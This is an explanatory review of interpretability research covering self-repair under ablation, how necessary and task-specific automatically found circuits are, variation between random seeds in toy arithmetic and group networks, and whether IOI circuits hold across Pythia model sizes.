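When a researcher disables the name movers in GPT-2 small, backup heads take over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how common such self-repair is, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers ran the model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They resample-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

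"The Hydra Effect" compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and the later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

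Part of the reason was that a later attention layer increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest was that late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top token, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also quite regular at some layers. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation accounted for 92% of the variance.

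Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. But the Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues can only speculate about the cause.

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text, typically a million tokens of it. They define self-repair as

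self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation alone makes the head look less than half as important as its direct contribution does.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. The repair was rarely complete, and it was noisy. For the same head, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by adding a fixed percentage to every measured effect. Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that the repair is incomplete. To find a circuit, researchers need only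 separate the important heads from the rest, and a few heads matter so much more than others that they stand out even after partial repair. Borderline heads may still be misclassified.

Some of the repair involves no other component at all. Before the model converts the final vector to logits, a step called LayerNorm divides it by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector. The new divisor, S′, is then smaller, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. For a head whose output goes straight to the final vector, with no later head or MLP reading it,

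change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In an invented example, the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda measured the LayerNorm scale for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Ablating the head shortened the vector that LayerNorm rescales on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For a head in the last attention layer, where only LayerNorm could change in response, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. They give a rough estimate that LayerNorm made up for 30% of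 a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the LayerNorm scale fixed, or using path patching.

### Reaction or release?

Rushing and Nanda describe how "self-repair" could be simpler than the term suggests, without later components detecting the damage and responding to it. If an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one reads that signal and subtracts 0.7x, removing the first also removes the subtraction. The logit falls by only 0.3x, although the later component is following the same rule as before.

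A single ablation can't distinguish these accounts, because it supplies only one point. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the dose. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asked them whether statements were true, and identified in each the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They then measured how much various later parts contributed to the verdict as they changed the signal in those neurons. A part that switches on when the signal is missing should stay flat and then jump. A part that always follows the same rule should give a straight line:

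contribution = own part + γ × λ

Of 81 later parts, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. The slope γ was negative in 52 of them, meaning that they oppose the main signal in the intact model and stop doing so when it is removed. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with a median error of 9% of each part's range. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

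These results make release the better explanation for the parts Ahmad and colleagues tested. But their main experiment covers one task with a one-word answer, and they chose the later parts because those parts' weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure, but the interventions differ: deleting a head's output usually shortens the final vector, while swapping a neuron's value for its value on a matched statement doesn't necessarily do so.

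Layers also seem to counteract each other when nothing is damaged. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, on nearly all tokens of ordinary text. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't account for the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

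### Removing or freezing the backups

Researchers can respond to self-repair by disabling the backups too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

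To do this, a researcher has to know which heads are backups. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can't always identify them, because a backup that does nothing until the main heads fail can look exactly like a head that never does anything. Their method removes each candidate head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks heads by how much larger the effect is without them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score was about 0.40, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to how badly the model is disrupted.

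The alternative is to freeze the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. With the name movers removed, freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing estimates how much the intact model relies on the name movers, while removing the backups along with the name movers shows whether the model has any other way to copy the name. Joint removal is needed to test predictions about a model that can't copy names at all, such as the prediction that neither name's logit will rise.

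Self-repair also complicates comparisons across sizes, because its strength varies. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the right name in IOI from six Pythia models, choosing the number of heads so that each model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation with the main backup heads frozen, and again after also freezing the copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. The table shows how much the logit difference fell in each case, with negative numbers where it rose.

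| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall, nothing frozen | Fall, backups frozen | Fall, backups and suppression frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The ablation removed a similar contribution from all six models, but the three smaller ones made up for all of it. Someone who saw only the third column would therefore wrongly conclude that only the three larger models depend on these heads. Much of the difference comes from the copy-suppression heads. In the intact 410-million model, they subtract about 1.1 logits from the right name's lead, and most of the repair consists of their subtracting less. In the 12-billion model they subtract only 0.2, so subtracting less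 can restore little of the lead.

Freezing doesn't simply restore the true figure, though. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the fall with everything frozen was twice the contribution removed, because holding a head fixed also affects the components that read from it. Each model size also had only one training run, so the seed could explain part of the pattern.

### Measuring necessity

Self-repair makes circuits look less important than they are. The opposite error comes from removing so much of a model that it would have failed anyway. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, guard against this by also removing a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. Their measure is

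necessity = (accuracy with random set removed − accuracy with circuit removed) / accuracy of intact model

Suppose an intact model scores 90% accuracy, and removing the circuit lowers this to 30%. If removing the random set leaves accuracy at 75%, necessity is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.50. If removing the random set lowers accuracy to 35%, necessity is only (35 − 30) / 90 = 0.06. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points in both cases, but in the second, almost any removal of that size would have lowered it about as much.

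Li and Subramani applied this measure to six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They tested five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. They used 1,000 examples per task to find the circuits and another 200 to measure the damage.

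Li and Subramani found the circuits automatically, using two attribution methods called EAP-IG and RelP. An attribution method estimates how much the score for the right answer would change if a researcher patched a given component with its activation from an altered input. Such methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all components at once, which avoids a separate run for each one. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the original and the altered input, while RelP uses a modified gradient from a single backward pass. For each example, the top 10% of components formed that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

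They did all this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

### Necessary but not specific

Two further measures concern how the circuit relates to its task. Reuse is the share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, so a high value means the same components recur across examples. The specificity gap is the number of points a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average number it loses when another task's circuit is removed. If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is removed, and an average of 58 when the other five circuits are removed one at a time, the gap is 2.

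| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Removing a task's circuit harms performance on that task far more than removing random components does, but removing the circuit for another task, even an unrelated one, does practically the same damage. Each task's circuit recurs across examples, but the circuits for different tasks also consist largely of the same parts. On average, two tasks' EAP-IG circuits shared 56% of their combined components.

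Circuit size is part of the reason, at least in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10% of the model's components has 24. MLP blocks made up at least 93% of each Gemma circuit that EAP-IG selected, so the ablation disabled most of the model's MLP blocks whatever the task. Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small fails at IOI without its MLPs. But in the Llama and Qwen models, most of each circuit consisted of attention heads, and the EAP-IG gap still averaged less than 3 points in every model. The RelP average combines a gap of about 13 points in the two Gemma models with one close to zero in the other three.

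Neurons show the opposite pattern. Removing a task's own neurons hurts it much more than removing another task's, but hardly any of the neurons that matter for one example matter for most of the others. IOI is an exception even here, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. A follow-up by Li and Subramani on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. They repeated the analysis with sparse-autoencoder features, which behaved much like neurons overall. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI sentences did no harm, but removing the top features of each individual sentence made the right name far less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the name differ from sentence to sentence. Low reuse may therefore be what we should expect if an explanation in terms of neurons is correct, since "Mary" and "Tom"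 need not involve the same ones.

Li and Subramani used zero ablation for the main experiments, but the results don't depend on it. With mean ablation, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. They tested no model above 4 billion parameters and no task with a long answer.

A predicted drop therefore supports an explanation only if the model can still do unrelated tasks after the same ablation. A researcher who removes a proposed IOI circuit should also report the model's performance on addition, repeated random tokens and ordinary text. If that collapses too, the result is hardly better evidence than the failure of a small model that is bad at everything. Most of the circuits in this study would fail that test, but an automatic search found them at a fixed size. Their failure doesn't show that a circuit worked out head by head, such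 as Wang and colleagues', would fail too.

### How far can the circuits be trusted?

The two attribution methods often disagreed about which components matter. Their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task, made up of heads and MLP blocks, shared 23% of their combined components, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. So when an ablation does less damage than predicted, the search method may have picked the wrong components, even if the model does use a compact circuit.

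High reuse is not good evidence of a mechanism either. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through ten checkpoints over about 4 trillion tokens of training. Under a stricter rule, which required a component to appear in 95% of examples, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. Yet the same components kept receiving high scores on addition, the science questions and the color questions, even though the model scored near chance on these tasks for most of training.

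Necessity was also hard to measure in those checkpoints, because a model at chance has little accuracy to lose. The clearest case was IOI, where a circuit built from the top 30% of components had a necessity of 0.50 to 0.70 from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, but only 0.09 to 0.13 after a final stage on selected data. The model also has just 272 components, so removing even a few at random does noticeable damage. On the color questions after the final stage, removing a random set did as much harm as removing the circuit built from the top 10%. Small models are therefore poor subjects for this kind of ablation, because there may be no harmless set to compare the circuit with.

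### Are shared parts a problem?

Li and Subramani raise a possible reply to their own criticism. A component that serves many tasks may still be a real part of the mechanism for each. Models could learn general operations, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text, and combine them in different ways. On this view, task circuits need not be distinct, and the shared core is worth studying in its own right.

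The reply is reasonable. A component can belong to the IOI circuit and also serve many other tasks, as the circuit's induction heads do. But the reply changes what the explanation predicts. If a head retrieves items from the text for several tasks, removing it should worsen performance on those tasks but not on tasks that need no retrieval. This is a strong prediction that could turn out to be false. If the component instead supports everything the model does, removing it can't help decide between two accounts of IOI.

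In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. One head sends 76% of its attention from the last token to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another attends largely to the tokens that matter in each prompt: digits in addition, truth values in logic, and names in IOI. This second head is a plausible general-purpose part, but its attention pattern alone doesn't show what it contributes, which path patching could test.

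A circuit can also include parts that matter mainly for one task, even when those parts are whole heads and MLP blocks, and a specificity test can find them. Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in every example, then split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task. For five of the six tasks, removing the core did the most damage, and the exclusive components were not very specific. Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on the other tasks.

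## Do models that differ only in random seed work the same way?

Before researchers attribute a difference between a small model and a large one to size, they need to know that it exceeds the usual variation between seeds.

This question is hard to answer for language models because even the best-known circuits leave out much of the computation. Several groups have instead trained tiny networks on exact mathematical problems, where they can test every possible input and may be able to work out the whole algorithm. Researchers have had to revise careful explanations of even these networks.

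### The clock and the pizza

The best-studied of these problems is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention they fixed, so that it always gave both numbers equal weight. Both networks learned to arrange the 59 numbers in circles. On one such circle, the embedding of a number a is

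(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

The whole number k, called the frequency, sets the order of the numbers around the circle. Each network learned several circles with different frequencies.

From there, the two networks seemed to proceed differently. The standard transformer appeared to use the clock algorithm, which an earlier study led by Neel Nanda described. The algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, and the total angle gives the answer. Adding angles requires multiplying parts of one embedding by parts of the other, which attention can do.

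The network with fixed attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm. It averages the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all equal 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2 o'clock and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock, so all three are on one line through the center. Each answer has its own line, and the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily, rather than multiplication.

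The two algorithms imply different logits for a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both expressions are highest at the right answer, but the extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks the logit as the two numbers get farther apart on the circle. Numbers directly opposite each other, such as 5 and 11 on the dial, have their midpoint at the center, which is on every line, and that circle therefore can't distinguish one answer from another.

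Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping one circle of the embeddings and deleting the rest. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula for 75%. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed when the two numbers were certain distances apart, as the pizza formula implies. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The standard transformer was still 100% accurate with three circles.

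When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the share of learned attention, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock, so this difference comes mainly from the design, not the seed. But the networks also varied beyond these two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task in these experiments had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not fully analyze.

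### A second look at modular addition

These results looked like a counterexample to universality. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one "clock" and one "pizza" model that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and examined the input to each whole group over every pair of numbers. In both models, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. A clock should produce only the rim.

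They explain this with a simple model of what a first-layer neuron receives:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The group's inputs form a disc if φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if they are unrelated. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the torus in MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side. Neither case gives a clock, and they conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

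This is strong evidence against the clock as a description of the standard transformer. It is weaker evidence that the two networks are the same throughout, because the studies measured different things. Zhong and colleagues looked mostly at outputs, which did differ. On a scale from 0 (the right answer's logit depends heavily on the distance between the two numbers) to 1 (it doesn't), the networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. Two networks can share an intermediate representation and still process it differently afterwards.

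Whether the networks work the same way also depends on how abstractly one describes them. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all follow one template, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency arranges the numbers on a circle and narrows the answer to a group of neighbors on it, and combining several frequencies leaves only one candidate.

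A template this loose could fit almost anything, but it does make a prediction. If a network picks its frequencies at random, the right answer's logit will probably beat all the others by a comfortable margin once the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the modulus, δ is the required margin as a share of the right answer's logit, and ρ is the probability of reaching that margin. For a margin of 10% and a probability of one half, 4 frequencies are enough for addition modulo 59, and 8 for addition modulo 5,900. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in an MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which learns every available frequency, about n/2.

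### Three explanations of the same task

Modular addition is a simple case of a broader task called group composition. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general algorithm for this task. It relies on the fact that one can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two rearrangements. Every group has a limited number of basic ways to do this, its irreducible representations. S5 has six, apart from a trivial one that gives every rearrangement the same value. The smallest, the sign representation, uses just the numbers 1 and −1, while the standard representation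 uses 4-by-4 matrices. For inputs a and b and a representation ρ, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings supply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The MLP multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, the network multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix for undoing c and adds up the diagonal entries. The sum is largest when c is the right answer.

The evidence from Chughtai and colleagues seemed good. In the network they studied most closely, the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Deleting the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the MLP activations raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the roughly 4.8 that random guessing gives. Replacing the neurons' activations with the entries of the predicted matrices lowered the loss.

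Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks with the same design on the same task and reached a different explanation, which involves no matrix multiplication. They noticed that each neuron's inputs took only a few values, which were constant within certain sets of rearrangements called cosets. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that send 1 to 5. In a neuron devoted to this coset, the contributions from the two inputs cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement belongs to it, so when the neuron is active, none of those 24 is the answer. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each pairing of object and place, and knowing which of them contain the answer identifies it.

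Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. They also tested a prediction that doesn't follow from the matrix account. If only cancellation between the two contributions matters, negative totals should be as informative as positive ones, even though the network's activation function sets negative totals to zero. Replacing that function with the absolute value lowered the loss, as predicted. Reversing the sign of only one input's contributions reduced accuracy to zero.

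Coset counting could also explain most of the earlier evidence. A network that in effect counts the cosets that contain both ab and c will produce logits that correlate with the sums in step 3, even if it never computes ρ(ab). Stander and colleagues found no evidence of the matrix lookup or the multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. Both had missed a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation of S5, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron uses a pair of vectors from the set, and a complete circuit has a neuron for every pair. A neuron built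 this way uses only one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Adding up the neurons' contributions over all pairs makes the logits depend only on how c differs from the right answer.

### Which explanation passed a stricter test?

Wu and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they could be used to prove something about a network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers. It then calculates the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must be right. A correct explanation should allow such a proof with less computation than trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

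Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 from different starting weights. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. The proofs they built from the coset account gave no guarantee for any network. They accept that this doesn't rule out the coset account, since they may have been too pessimistic when they formalized it as a proof.

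Wu and colleagues' own explanation also failed for many of the seeds. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and on inspection many of these did not match it. Some had no neuron for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a vector that should have been the same throughout the circuit varied between neurons, and these networks had higher loss and larger weights, perhaps because training had settled on a poorer solution. If they had examined only one network, Wu and colleagues might easily have picked one that matched the explanation and assumed that the rest did too.

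Wu and colleagues also cast doubt on the interventions that had supported the coset account. They repeated them on a network where that account could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. The success of Stander and colleagues' predictions therefore did little to rule out other explanations. The same can happen when a researcher predicts only that a weaker model will fail.

### Weak and strong universality

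Chughtai and colleagues tested two forms of universality. In the weak form, separately trained networks share only a general method, while in the strong form they also share representations. They trained networks with four seeds on each of seven groups, and another 50 networks on S5. All the networks seemed to use the same family of algorithms, but which representations they used, and how many, varied with the seed. Most of the 50 networks used two, typically sign and standard, while some used more. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

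Their matrix-multiplication algorithm has not held up, but their separate finding that networks vary between seeds still stands. In an idealized setting, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) traces such variation to the random starting weights, which favor no particular representation, so each non-trivial one is equally likely to dominate a given neuron.

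Networks trained on S5 learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that the standard representation appeared much more often than another with matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues' explanation, the better of the two, accounts for this difference. The smallest set of vectors for the standard representation has 5 members, so its circuit needs at least 25 of the layer's 128 neurons. The smallest set for the other has 10, so its circuit needs at least 100. Networks also learn the six representations less often as the size of this smallest set increases. Nobody can yet predict which representations a given seed will produce, but the frequencies across many seeds are less arbitrary than they first appeared.

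### Attention heads in retrained language models

Nobody can write out a language model's complete algorithm and check it against models trained from different seeds, so researchers compare parts of the models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They trained 24 of the configurations 50 times each. These had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and used one of two training methods. The other two configurations had the design of GPT-2 small, one for each training method, and were trained 5 times each.

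To measure the stability of a head, Bali and colleagues compared its attention patterns with those of heads in the other runs:

1. They ran both models on 100 prompts and recorded how much attention each head gave from every token to every earlier one.
2. For two heads, they calculated the cosine similarity of these patterns on each prompt, which is 1 if the patterns are identical up to scale, and averaged it over the prompts.
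3. In each other run, they took the most similar head in the same layer.
4. They averaged these best scores over all the other runs.

A head that attends to the previous token would score close to 1 if all the other runs had such a head in the same layer, even at a different head index.

Stability was high in the early and late layers and lowest in the middle. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, it was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers grew with the depth of the model. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, the scores rose only slightly and the dip remained, so the dip wasn't just due to the same heads forming a layer earlier or later. Matches for the middle heads were more often in neighboring layers, though, which agrees with Trott's finding that the layer of previous-token heads varies between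 seeds.

The scores are hard to interpret. Attention is never negative, so even unrelated heads have a similarity above zero, and a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. Within a single model, heads in the early and late layers also resemble one another more than middle-layer heads do, which makes a close match in another run easier to find. Part of the dip in the middle layers may therefore reflect how specialized those heads are. The scores also depend on the text, and fell sharply as Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. The measure covers only where heads attend, so two matching heads could still write different things into the residual stream.

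Bali and colleagues zero-ablated each head and measured how much perplexity rose. Perplexity is higher when a model gives less probability to the actual next token. In deeper layers, ablating the less stable heads tended to raise perplexity more than ablating others in the same layer, so researchers can't dismiss the unstable heads as unimportant. However, the correlations within layers were small and noisy, and zero ablation can do damage unrelated to what a head normally contributes.

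The choice of optimizer also affected stability. Half the configurations used Adam and half used AdamW, a version that shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs, with almost no effect on perplexity. Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights contribute to instability, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Two developers could therefore train equally good models and find that one model's circuits are easier to reproduce than the other's.

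Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. It would explain this if different sets of heads can produce much the same total. But they measured the stream with a different similarity score, so the scores are not directly comparable.

### Unusual runs

Occasionally a seed produces a worse model, such as the two outliers among the 410-million-parameter Pythia runs. Their weights showed signs of trouble well before their scores dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues summarized each checkpoint with statistics such as the size and spread of its weights, then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but the outliers left one state too early and later returned to a previous one. Statistical models fitted to Pythia models with 31 to 160 million parameters also identified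 the two bad runs, but one fitted to the 14-million-parameter models did not. The method is of limited use as a warning system because its predictions were reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

The other runs developed in similar ways. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' activations. For a given model size, the classifiers improved at about the same points in the models' training whatever the seed. This shows that the same information becomes available in each run, but not that the models use it or compute it in the same way.

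### At what level do seeds agree?

Models trained from different seeds are most alike in overall performance, in what information is present and when it appears, and in their general method. The evidence about method is more limited for language models than for the toy networks, but it includes Dahiya and Blondin's study, in which all ten Pythia-160M runs seemed to learn copying before suppression. Models from different seeds are less alike in which representations they use, which layer a given head is in and exactly where it attends.

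A more abstract explanation will therefore hold for more seeds but will usually predict less. For example, many modular-addition networks combine several partial clues about the sum, but knowing this is little help in predicting which pairs of numbers a network will get wrong when one of its circles is removed. The pizza formula predicts those errors, though only for networks that follow it.

Variation between seeds provides a baseline for comparing models of different sizes. If the middle-layer heads of two models that differ only in seed have a similarity of 0.70, then a similarity of 0.70 between a small model and a large one is no evidence that size changed anything. A researcher with only one run of each size can still test whether both models copy names and suppress the repeated one, but can't attribute a difference in where they do it to size.

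## Do explanations found in small models hold in larger ones?

Researchers have found that Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters perform IOI in much the same steps. The evidence is weaker for other tasks and for comparisons across model families, and little exists for models above a few billion parameters.

### Four tasks in one family

Later work usually starts from Tigges and colleagues, who looked for circuits in six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at every available checkpoint. Besides IOI, they chose three tasks that small models can manage:

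- **Gendered pronouns:** after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", the model should prefer "he" to "she".
- **Greater-than:** after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should give two digits above 32.
- **Subject-verb agreement:** after "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

They found the circuits with EAP-IG, the attribution method that Li and Subramani also used, but scored the connections between components instead of the components themselves. For each model and checkpoint, they kept the highest-scoring connections and replaced the activations passing through all the others with activations from an altered sentence, such as one in which Mary gives John the drink. The circuit was the smallest set of connections that reached 80% of the full model's score, and they searched sets of up to 5% of all connections.

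Finding a circuit this way identifies its parts but not what they do, so Tigges and colleagues tested each attention head in the circuit for four kinds of behaviour that earlier studies had described.

| Kind of head | What it does | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Continues a repeated pattern | Attention to the token after the earlier occurrence, on repeated random tokens |
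| Successor head | Raises the next item in a series, such as "Wednesday" after "Tuesday" | Share of such pairs for which the head's weights favor the right item over all the others |
| Name mover | Copies the name it attends to | Share of names that reach the top five tokens when the head attends only to the name |
| Copy-suppression head | Lowers a token that occurred earlier and that the model is about to predict | Share of the head's effect that remains after ablating everything else it does |

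They then summed each score over the heads in the circuit and tracked the totals through training. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens across the model sizes, during or just before the improvement in IOI. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability came immediately afterwards. Copy-suppression heads formed in the same period as the name movers, but at different speeds and to different strengths.

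### The heads change but the steps remain

Individual attention heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost its successor behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's scores on the tasks stayed level throughout.

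Tigges and colleagues therefore checked whether the method had changed along with the heads. They worked out the IOI circuit of the finished 160-million model by path patching and reduced it to three ratios:

1. the share of all heads' direct effect on the logit difference that comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads;
2. the share of earlier heads' effect on the name movers that comes from S-inhibition heads;
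3. the share of earlier heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

If a model switched to another method, attention heads of unknown type would take over some of the effect, and at least one of the three ratios would fall. The ratios were calculated for each model size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, this was done at every checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and in the others at about a third of the checkpoints. The first ratio stayed above 70% and the other two mostly above 50%, with no sudden shifts in any model.

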